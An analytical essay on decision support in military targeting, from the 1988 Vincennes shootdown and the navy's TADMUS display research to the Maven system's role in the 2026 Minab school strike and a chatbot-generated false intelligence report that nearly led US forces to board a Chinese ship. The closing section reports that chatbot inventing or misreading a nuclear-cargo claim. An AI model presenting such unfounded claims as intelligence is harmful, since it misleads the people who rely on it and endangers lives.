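Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47. The ship's radar picked it up at once, 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet. Under standing orders, the crew labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as they did any aircraft coming from Iran. An operator checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

From 06:49 the ship broadcast warnings, five on a military distress frequency and four on the international civilian one, but nobody answered. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the civilian frequency. He also found the warnings ambiguous, because pilots could not easily tell which aircraft the ship was addressing.

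At 06:50 an operator reported a transponder code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Another operator labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screens. A minute later the crew told the regional task force commander that they intended to fire at 20 miles unless the fighter turned away. He agreed but wanted the aircraft warned first. He had no live data link, so he could not independently check the identification.

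At about this time an officer jumped up and called "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. When the aircraft came within 20 miles at 06:52, Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Over the next two minutes a petty officer reported on the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and towards the end he was shouting. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the aircraft. The missiles launched 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship.

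### What the system recorded and what the crew believed

| | Recorded by Aegis | Shown to the crew | Believed by the captain and his advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, past 12,000 feet when Rogers turned the key | A number on individual consoles, nothing on the large screens | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | A number on the consoles | Accelerating, with 445 knots in the ship's later report |
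| Transponder | Only code 6760, in a mode that civilian and military aircraft share | The same code, plus a military code that appeared briefly on a separate indicator | A code used by Iranian F-14s |
| Route | 3.4 miles from the centre of an airway 20 miles wide | The airway as a single line | Off the usual airline path, then turning to attack |
| Type of aircraft | Nothing, since Aegis could not identify types | "F-14", entered by an operator | An F-14 |

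The transponder error came from a setting on the separate indicator. A transponder answers a ship's radio query with a code, and the indicator picked up answers only from a zone that the operator moved by hand. He placed the zone over Flight 655 at take-off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, so the military code may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The main computer never linked the code to Flight 655.

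The altitude error is harder to explain. The consoles showed only the current altitude, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, the crew had to compare it with an earlier number from memory. Rogers did not normally read these figures. His air-warfare adviser passed on the petty officer's reports without checking the console in front of him. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," the adviser testified. *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew of culpable conduct but faulted an officer, whom the article names, for not verifying what he told the captain.

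Three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached this conclusion independently. If they had not, their agreement added little evidence, as with the agreement among NORAD's screens in 1979.

False beliefs about the aircraft also persisted after the shooting. Hours later, the ship's crew still reported that it had been at 7,800 feet and descending. Crowe first told the public that it had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares these claims with Fogarty's findings. Several crew members remembered the 7,800-foot figure, and Fogarty traced one of these memories to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the wreck fell towards the sea.

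### Scenario fulfillment

Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the recordings and the testimony. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects a certain course of events unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. By this explanation, the petty officer was already sure that an F-14 was attacking, and he perceived a descent because he expected an attacking plane to descend. This would be the reverse of automation bias, since he contradicted a machine that was correct.

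The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and nobody can now establish what the petty officer saw. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer called out only the distance, which was falling mile by mile, and his listeners took the numbers for thousands of feet. Or the petty officer may have read the wrong figure from the console, an error that a clearer display could prevent. If he distorted what he saw, a clear number might not have been enough, and the crew would have needed something that put the evidence against their view in front of them.

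The organisation of the room also contributed. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and left a less experienced one to coordinate the operators. Crist thought this had removed a second check on the operators' reports. A 1992 thesis published on The Black Vault, a website of declassified documents, also examines organisational and contextual factors, after other studies had concentrated on stress.

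The crew of the frigate USS Sides tracked the same aircraft from about 18 miles away and heard the Vincennes call it an F-14. The captain of the Sides saw an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat. His reasons included its course relative to his ship, the absence of radar signals and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of his operators had taken it for an Iranian pilgrimage flight. They said they told an officer, who did not remember hearing this. The case shows that a crew could hear the aircraft called an F-14 without treating it as a threat, but the comparison is only partial because the Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

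Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the reported descent mattered. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal in Rogers's decision to fire. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield during a battle and ignoring warnings. He added that even at 13,000 feet the aircraft could have attacked within the next nine miles.

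### Two theories of how experts decide

The navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the programme to both the Stark and the Vincennes incidents. The Stark's captain held his fire during a real attack, while the Vincennes's captain shot down an airliner. A tool that only made crews slower to fire would therefore have reduced the risk of shooting down another airliner but increased the risk of failing to respond to an attack.

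Earlier decision aids had often followed a classical model, in which people list every option, score each one against weighted criteria and choose the one with the highest total. Hutchins and colleagues considered this too slow for a crew with minutes to act and turned to research on what experienced people do in practice.

One theory was the psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision. An expert matches the situation to a pattern from past experience, which brings a typical response to mind, and checks whether that response is workable before acting. This is fast, but a false cue can call up the wrong pattern. On the Vincennes, a closing course and an F-14 code matched the pattern of a fighter attack.

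The second theory, explanation-based reasoning, covers cases where evidence is missing or contradictory. People build a causal story that accounts for the facts and fill the gaps with assumptions. Rogers knew that no radar signals had come from the aircraft, which suggested it was not a fighter, but he also knew that F-14s could fly with their radar off. In his review, Crowe pointed out that an attacker might choose an airway as cover. Each assumption is reasonable, but a story that needs many of them is less likely to be true, and people under pressure may not notice how many they have made.

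Analysts found that 87 per cent of Aegis crews' exchanges about what was happening involved matching features to known patterns and 12 per cent involved building stories. Teams in early TADMUS experiments repeated some of the errors of 1988. They remembered climbing aircraft as descending, confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and kept their first assessment of an aircraft after new information contradicted it.

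### The display, module by module

The researchers built a prototype display with six modules for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, the officer who helps the captain direct the fight. It used data already available on the ship and did not recommend whether to fire. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish a command display, which tells users what to do, from a status display, which shows them what is known. They preferred status displays because users could then check the reasons for an action as serious as firing a missile.

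The track summary showed an aircraft's course, speed, altitude and other current data in a labelled layout, along with the system's assessment of whether the aircraft was a threat. The track history plotted altitude against distance from the ship and kept earlier positions on the screen, so an officer could see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending without remembering numbers. It also marked the range of the ship's weapons and of those the aircraft might carry.

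Below these, the response manager listed the actions the rules of engagement called for, such as a warning or a defensive measure. A bar for each action marked the earliest and latest points at which it would be useful, and colours showed which actions the crew had taken. The researchers added this module because most errors in the early experiments were omissions.

Two modules helped users match patterns and divide their attention. One used coloured squares to show how well each of an aircraft's features fitted a typical threat or non-threat. The other ranked all aircraft and ships by priority and listed recent alerts.

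The "basis for assessment" module was meant for ambiguous cases. For a possible conclusion, such as "threat" or "non-threat", it listed the evidence for and against it and the assumptions a person would have to accept to believe it. It also flagged missing information. Users could switch to another conclusion and see how the same facts looked under it. To call an aircraft a threat, for example, an officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon. Seeing that assumption written down, the officer might think of sending a friendly aircraft to look.

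For Flight 655, such a module might have shown something like this:

| | Attacking F-14 | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Airfield used by fighters, closing course, no reply to warnings, one reading of an F-14 code | Steady climb, position inside the airway, no fighter radar signals |
| Assumptions needed | Its radar is off, it is using the airway as cover, and it will attack from a height or dive later | It left late, its pilots are not listening to the distress frequency, and the F-14 code came from another aircraft |

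### What the experiment found

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a test of the prototype in a simulated combat information center. Eight experienced teams, each centred on a captain and a tactical action officer, ran two scenarios with their usual displays and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in all. The researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, where many aircraft and ships of uncertain intent appeared within a short time.

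At set moments, the researchers asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the prototype identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. Late in the scenario, teams did about equally well with and without it, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

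The prototype did not change how many contacts the teams warned or illuminated with fire-control radar, acts that another state might find provocative. The researchers had predicted that better-informed teams would delay such acts. Afterwards, they suggested that officers who understood the situation well might have felt comfortable waiting, but a null result is weak evidence for that.

The teams spoke less with the prototype, mainly because they had less need to read sensor data to one another. According to the abstract, they sent significantly fewer clarifying messages, but the detailed results show no overall difference in that category. Questions about speed, altitude and electronic signals became less common, but questions about an aircraft's position on the map did not, because the prototype and the map were not linked. The share of talk about a contact's intentions stayed the same,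 so there is no sign that the teams used the time saved to discuss other explanations.

Observers checked once a minute and found the officers looking at the prototype in 66 per cent of samples. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its ease of use at 4.16 out of 5. They liked the basis for assessment and thought it would help prevent attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. But they spent more of their time on the modules in the upper half of the screen, which were designed for quick decisions.

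These results support the display as a whole, at least for experienced officers in a simulator. It is unclear how much the list of conflicting evidence contributed, because Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test modules separately. They also did not report how often teams fired on harmless aircraft, the error that had led to the programme. Later experiments on machine advice have tested more directly whether people question what a tool shows them.

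The display was still a research prototype in 1996. The researchers were testing a second version, with its own map and an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. They had dropped the coloured squares, which officers disliked and did not use as intended. They planned more research and reported no installation on warships. The programme's training work was also aimed at crews at sea. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced shipboard trainer that taught decision-making skills but did not put the new display into the combat information center.

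### Would more information overload the crew?

One objection is that a crew under fire already has too much to read. Rogers was following a gun battle on his own screen. He might have ignored a new panel of evidence, or it might have distracted him from the boats.

The TADMUS researchers agreed that existing systems overloaded people, but they blamed how the data was presented. They replaced numbers with graphics where they could, so that a captain could see a rising line instead of having to remember two altitudes and subtract them. They also put the modules for fast decisions above those for decisions that needed more thought. The fall in voice traffic suggests that the prototype removed some work.

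Their answer is convincing for the track history but less so for the basis for assessment, which relied on text. Officers found text-heavy modules harder to use and said the list of evidence helped most when they had time. The unpopular coloured squares also show that a module based on a sound theory can still add clutter.

### Would it have changed the decision in 1988?

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the Aegis command system, but Crowe believed that neither of the main errors was decisive by itself. A calculation with invented numbers shows how both could be right.

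Suppose that an attack and an airliner seemed equally likely before the two false reports. Suppose also that an F-14 code was nine times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner, a descent five times as likely from an attacker, and a steady climb five times as likely from an airliner. If the two clues are independent, the code and the descent together raise the probability of an attack to about 98 per cent (odds of 45 to 1). Correcting only the altitude lowers it to 64 per cent (9 to 5), correcting only the code lowers it to 83 per cent (5 to 1), and correcting both lowers it to 17 per cent (1 to 5). If firing on an airliner and failing to fire on an attacker would do equal harm, the rule for acting on an alarm sets the threshold at 50 per cent, so Rogers should hold his fire only if both errors are corrected.

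A plot of altitude could have corrected the first error in the time available. At 380 knots the airliner took about nine and a half seconds to cover a nautical mile, and seeing that a line is rising takes a second or two. But Rogers would have had to look at the plot, or his adviser would have had to check it before repeating the petty officer's report. Crowe recommended displaying the word "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, a simpler remedy with much the same effect.

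To expose the transponder error, the new display would have had to show the provenance of the operator's "F-14" label, meaning the record of which sources and which human or machine steps produced it. The record would have shown that one operator had seen the code briefly on a separate indicator and that the main computer had never attached it to this aircraft. Without that record, a display that accepted the label as evidence would have repeated the mistake in a more convincing form. The TADMUS papers describe lists of evidence but no such record for each item.

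The list would probably have come too late in the last 30 seconds, when Rogers was hearing reports of a descent and the aircraft was nearing the range where his defensive missiles became less effective. It had a better chance of helping at 06:51, when the officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial and about three minutes remained. He said this once in a noisy room, while the large screens showed the "F-14" label. A display that listed both explanations could have prompted someone to check the code again or read the altitude twice.

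## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A US military database had for years wrongly listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The false "F-14" label on the Vincennes, by comparison, was a few minutes old when the captain fired. The command that oversaw the Minab attack used the Maven Smart System, an AI-DSS that combines intelligence from many sources, proposes targets and helps staff turn them into strike plans.

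### How Maven became a targeting system

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven day to day, was an intelligence officer. In the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, he had worked with analogue records and struggled to keep track of roadside bombs. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that much of Cukor's fight was to bypass the intelligence side and deliver AI straight to the people who run operations.

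Google, the Pentagon's first technology partner on Maven, withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir took its place (Shabibi 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The software began as a way to track terrorists. Breaking Defense reported that the project's team later worked with the army's 18th Airborne Corps to apply it to war between major powers. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) examines how the corps and the project brought commercial software into military use.

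In the best-known result from the corps, a Georgetown University study found that one artillery unit did the work of 2,000 staff with 20 people, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. This comparison does not measure accuracy. In tests, Maven reportedly identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the corps.

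By May 2025 more than 20,000 military personnel were using Maven. In March 2026, three weeks into the war, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that a memo gave the system long-term funding as a "program of record". Every US regional command already used Maven.

### From data feed to proposed strike

According to Air Force Times, Maven first combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in a single interface. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson put the number of data feeds at more than 179.

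Computer vision then searches the images for objects of military interest, but a detection alone is not enough to identify a target. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but the detection did not show who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Shabibi, the men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim.

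Maven also uses a language model to process the combined intelligence, which in the Iran war was Anthropic's Claude. Claude helped planners sort information, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Hours before the bombing began, the Trump administration had announced a ban on government use of Anthropic's products, after a dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The military had six months to phase Claude out and kept using it in the meantime.

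Maven also recommends a weapon for each target, taking into account stockpiles and how weapons have performed against similar targets. It then assembles these choices into a strike package, the plan for carrying out an attack. People decide whether to approve it. Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026) reports Palantir's position that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

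Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated the last steps at a Palantir event in March 2026. Briefly's *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven* quotes him describing how the user moves from a detection to a course of action to a strike: "left click, right click, left click". Staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, which took hours but may also have given more people a chance to notice a mistake.

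### Capacity, nominations and strikes

Public discussion of Maven often runs together how many targets it can process, how many it proposes and how many the military hits.

| Quantity | Reported figure | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About 1,000 targets a day before language models, 5,000 with them | Manson, in GZERO Media |
| Nominations | Hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities | The Washington Post, relayed by The Decoder |
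| Strikes | About 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than 12,000 by early April | US Central Command, cited by Manson to Hendrix |

There is no basis for saying that Maven proposed 5,000 targets a day in Iran, let alone that US forces struck that many. If the system suggested only hundreds, many of the first day's targets probably came from elsewhere. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, American officials had been preparing possible targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Hudson claims in an opinion piece that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. That figure needs confirmation, and "supported" might mean only that staff viewed the target on Maven's map.

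The number of strikes is also weak evidence of what AI contributed, since a large air force with a prepared list can hit many targets without it. Manson herself said the first day's total need not be due to AI. Better evidence for higher tempo comes from Central Command, which said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds. These savings are for individual steps, however, so they do not show how much sooner a strike took place once staff had checked the results.

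### How long is there to check a target?

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 5,000 targets a day is one every 17 seconds. A single reviewer who never slept would have that long for each. For a team, suppose that each person works 12 hours a day and that one person checks each target:

minutes per target = reviewers × 12 × 60 / targets per day

| Reviewers | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
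| 20 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 500 | 6 hours | 72 minutes |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 4 hours 48 minutes |

If two people have to check every target independently, the time per check halves. The team sizes are examples, but the first and last rows match the artillery unit's 20 people and the 2,000 they replaced. At Maven's full capacity, the team of 20 would have three minutes per target and the team of 2,000 almost five hours. A force can use the software to reduce staff or to check targets more carefully, but a commander who is promised staff reductions should not also expect more careful checks.

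Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. He could see little of why the software had flagged them. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call, which is consistent with Manson's account because a commander may still have rejected some of the targets he accepted. But the commander then decides on a list that the targeter has barely checked, and this second approval provides little protection if the commander assumes the targeter checked it properly.

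Congress took up this problem at a hearing on 16 September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The arithmetic supports the warning for a small team at full capacity, but it does not show that reviewers in the Iran war had only seconds to review each target. They could have had weeks to review targets chosen before the war.

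### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that an IRGC naval unit had occupied. Walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website and had been visible online for years, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents.

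The fullest account of how the school became a target comes from a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, which NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises. More than two dozen current and former US officials told Bloomberg anonymously that American analysts had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but had logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to label the site an IRGC facility. Cukor had wanted Maven to bring separate records like these together, but combining 179 feeds does not help if the crucial note is in another system.

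The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. The dates are hard to reconcile, since an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The Pentagon has not released its findings, which might explain the discrepancy.

Sources also differ on the number of dead:

- A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths.
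- Bloomberg's investigation gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.
- In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175.
- Iranian state media first gave 165 and later 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

Responsibility for the missile is much clearer. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. By 11 March, a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault, a US official told Michigan Public. President Donald Trump had suggested that Iran was responsible, and in July he said nobody would ever be able to establish what happened.

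Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, as having achieved nothing for human rights.

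The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. Associated Press (2026) found no final accounting after more than 120 days. Officials told Bloomberg that investigators had effectively finished months earlier. The findings were still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from officials who chose what to tell reporters and may have wanted to shift the blame.

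### Haste and missing reviewers

The officials described several failures that made one another worse. The administration's order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. With Maven, work on proposed target lists took minutes, where it had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams by about 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. The specialists on these teams map where civilians live and work and look for ways to attack that endanger them less. None of them reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require them to.

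Cutting the team from ten specialists to one would have reduced the time available to review each target tenfold, whatever the deadline. In a hypothetical two-week review of 1,000 pre-planned targets, working 12 hours a day, the remaining specialist would have had ten minutes per target. The former team would have had 100 minutes, probably enough to compare a recent satellite image with the database and search for the site's name online.

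As with the Gaza target lists, superiors set the deadline. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially in an operation that a government launches by choice. Waiting a day to check the list might have made the attack less of a surprise, but the planners did not have to skip the check to respond to an incoming missile.

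### Was AI to blame?

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US forces used AI tools to help plan the campaign | Established | Central Command has confirmed it, and Manson's reporting identifies Maven |
| Maven recommended the school site as a target for the first day | Alleged | Anonymous officials in Bloomberg's account |
| Staff relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence | Alleged | The same officials |
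| Palantir's software was at fault | Disputed | Palantir says there is no evidence of this |
| An AI system decided by itself to attack the school | Not established | Central Command says people keep the final authority |

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also concludes that the available reporting does not show an AI system deciding independently to attack. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was outside the inquiry. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on sources who blame people. None of this excludes a role for AI, because a person can make the final decision on a recommendation that software produced from bad data.

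The false label predated the software and would have misled a slower staff too. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as the central failure and argues that this failure shows the US military did not take all feasible precautions. The question about Maven is whether it made people less likely to catch the error.

Bloomberg reported that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". If Maven was not checking for these problems, the absence of a flag was not evidence that the intelligence was current and consistent.

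Suppose, with invented numbers, that one database entry in 50 is out of date. Staff who believe that Maven catches 90 per cent of such entries will expect about two to remain on a list of 1,000 targets. If Maven does not check for them, about 20 will remain, and the staff's mistaken belief will have given them a reason to skip their own check.

CNN's sources, as relayed by The New Arab, described a different failure. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but people ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts might concern different software or staff, and they point to different causes. Ignoring a warning is the opposite of automation bias, although people may do it because a tool produces too many warnings. If most targets in Iran rested on intelligence that was several years old, a warning about its age would have appeared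 on much of the list and done little to distinguish the school from other targets.

If the system lacked a check, it needs a new function. Palantir has reportedly added one that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. If staff were ignoring existing warnings, adding more would do little good, and the system would need to block the target until a named person had cleared it.

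### Early Maven use in Somalia

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) analyses Maven's early use in Somalia. The analysis, published on 18 November 2026 by The Intercept and Airwars, an organisation that documents civilian harm in war, found that civilian deaths rose, as the title states. It found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm, although the system's supporters argue that AI protects civilians by making targeting more accurate.

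According to Manson's reporting, Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle Airbase, a US special forces base in Somalia, after developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. The US had already been conducting raids and drone strikes there for more than a decade, so Shabibi could compare civilian harm before and after Maven was introduced. He could not separate strikes that used Maven from those that did not, because the number of AI-aided strikes is classified.

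The US military may not have that information either. According to Airwars (2026), a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes. The question arose from the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in a US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024. A US official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally.

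Looser rules for strikes in Somalia could also have increased civilian deaths without any AI, which makes the timing hard to interpret. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump reportedly declared parts of the country areas of active hostilities. This removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Commanders also gained more freedom to carry out airstrikes and ground raids, according to The War Horse.

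It also matters whether a study counts total deaths or deaths per strike:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilian deaths per strike

A tool that finds targets faster can reduce the number of civilians killed per strike but increase the total killed, if it leads to more strikes. Suppose that a force carries out 20 strikes in a year and kills an average of 0.5 civilians in each, or ten in total. With a new tool, it carries out 60 strikes and kills an average of 0.3 civilians in each, or 18 in total. The tool's supporters and critics could then both cite accurate figures for their side.

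A better comparison would be between the months from April to November 2017 and the period after Maven arrived, since the looser rules applied in both. Even this would involve few strikes, and changes in the fighting could still explain a difference. Ideally, researchers would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but that requires the records the military says it lacks.

The casualty data add some uncertainty. According to Hiiraan Online, the broad criteria Airwars uses for its Somalia records help to capture covert US strikes but risk including attacks by other forces. Such errors would have little effect on the trend if they were equally common before and after December 2017, but if reporting improved over those years, that could explain some of the apparent rise.

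The study is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that Maven demonstrably protected civilians than for the claim that it killed more of them. The burden of showing a benefit is on the system's promoters, and the Brennan Center notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

### Gospel and Lavender

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) classes Israel's Gospel and Lavender with Maven as decision support because humans make the final decisions. An anonymous Israeli source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. One person reviewing Maven's full capacity of 5,000 targets a day, working around the clock, would have about 17 seconds for each, though this figure is a calculation rather than an account of how anyone worked.

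The Israeli military disputes the reports. In April 2024 it denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot check either version without records of what the analysts saw and how long they spent examining each target.

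The systems also differ in what a reviewer can verify. Lavender reportedly rated people by how likely they were to be militants, and a reviewer who spends longer on the same ambiguous data may learn little. In Minab, a recent photograph or a web search could have shown whether the building was a school. More time for review would have helped much more there than in many of the cases reported from Gaza.

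### Whether to strike at all

Even if a target list contained no errors, someone would still have to decide whether to attack anything on it. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, draws on British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser assesses whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser assesses whether it should. A lawful strike may still anger a state whose help is needed for a settlement, divide a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people.

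A ranking cannot answer the second question by itself, because it has a top entry even when every strike would be a mistake. Let *s* be the military value of a target and *k* a political cost that any strike would incur, such as the cost of starting a war:

net value = *s* − *k*

If three targets have values of 9, 6 and 4 and *k* is 10, their net values are −1, −4 and −6. The ranking is the same, but the best decision is to strike none of them. A planner who sees only the ranking cannot tell this case from one in which *k* is zero. Once a war has begun, leaders have already incurred much of *k*, so staff who use a tool mainly in wartime may not notice that it leaves *k* out. In a crisis before a war, *k* may matter more than the value of any target on the list.

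Scoring targets one at a time also leaves out their combined effect. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, planners sought targets whose loss could paralyse Iran's military before Tehran could respond. Each strike might look limited on its own, but an opponent who sees a thousand of them may conclude that its government's survival is at stake. An opponent who expects such an attack also has a reason to fire first. Estimating this danger requires considering the whole plan and how the other side would interpret it.

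A tool that drafts a legal justification for every strike also makes it easier to argue for a strike than against one. Palantir's new search for disqualifying evidence partly corrects this imbalance, much as the navy's experimental display listed evidence against an officer's conclusion. But the search looks for reasons why a site may be the wrong target, so a correctly identified naval base would pass even if bombing it would widen the war.

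Maven's designers arguably never meant it to decide on war or peace. The Trump administration ordered the assault on Iran, and no public evidence shows that the software influenced that choice. On this point, the case counts against the argument that fast tools take decisions away from political leaders, since the leaders chose the war and set its pace. A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. If staff can prepare a thousand strikes quickly while diplomats need days to work out a proposal, the military option may reach leaders first and in far more detail.

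A mistake can also involve a country outside the fighting, as when an AI-assisted report in the same war nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

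## The AI-assisted report that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report identified its cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had generated the report's false central claim, and an analyst had then used AI to write it up as official intelligence. In Minab, by contrast, people had created the false label years before the software existed.

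Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the incident public on 18 September in a CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which cited four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. The account therefore depends on people whose access and motives outsiders cannot judge.

### From a manifest to a boarding party

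Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii provided intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

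Officers treated the report as regular intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, all four sources described the move to intercept the ship, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. Military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake.

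CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, which makes the error hard to diagnose. The chatbot may have misread an ambiguous entry, since many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. Or it may have invented the connection, as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* suggests. An analyst who opened the manifest would probably have caught an invented connection at once, but would have needed some technical knowledge to question a plausible misreading.

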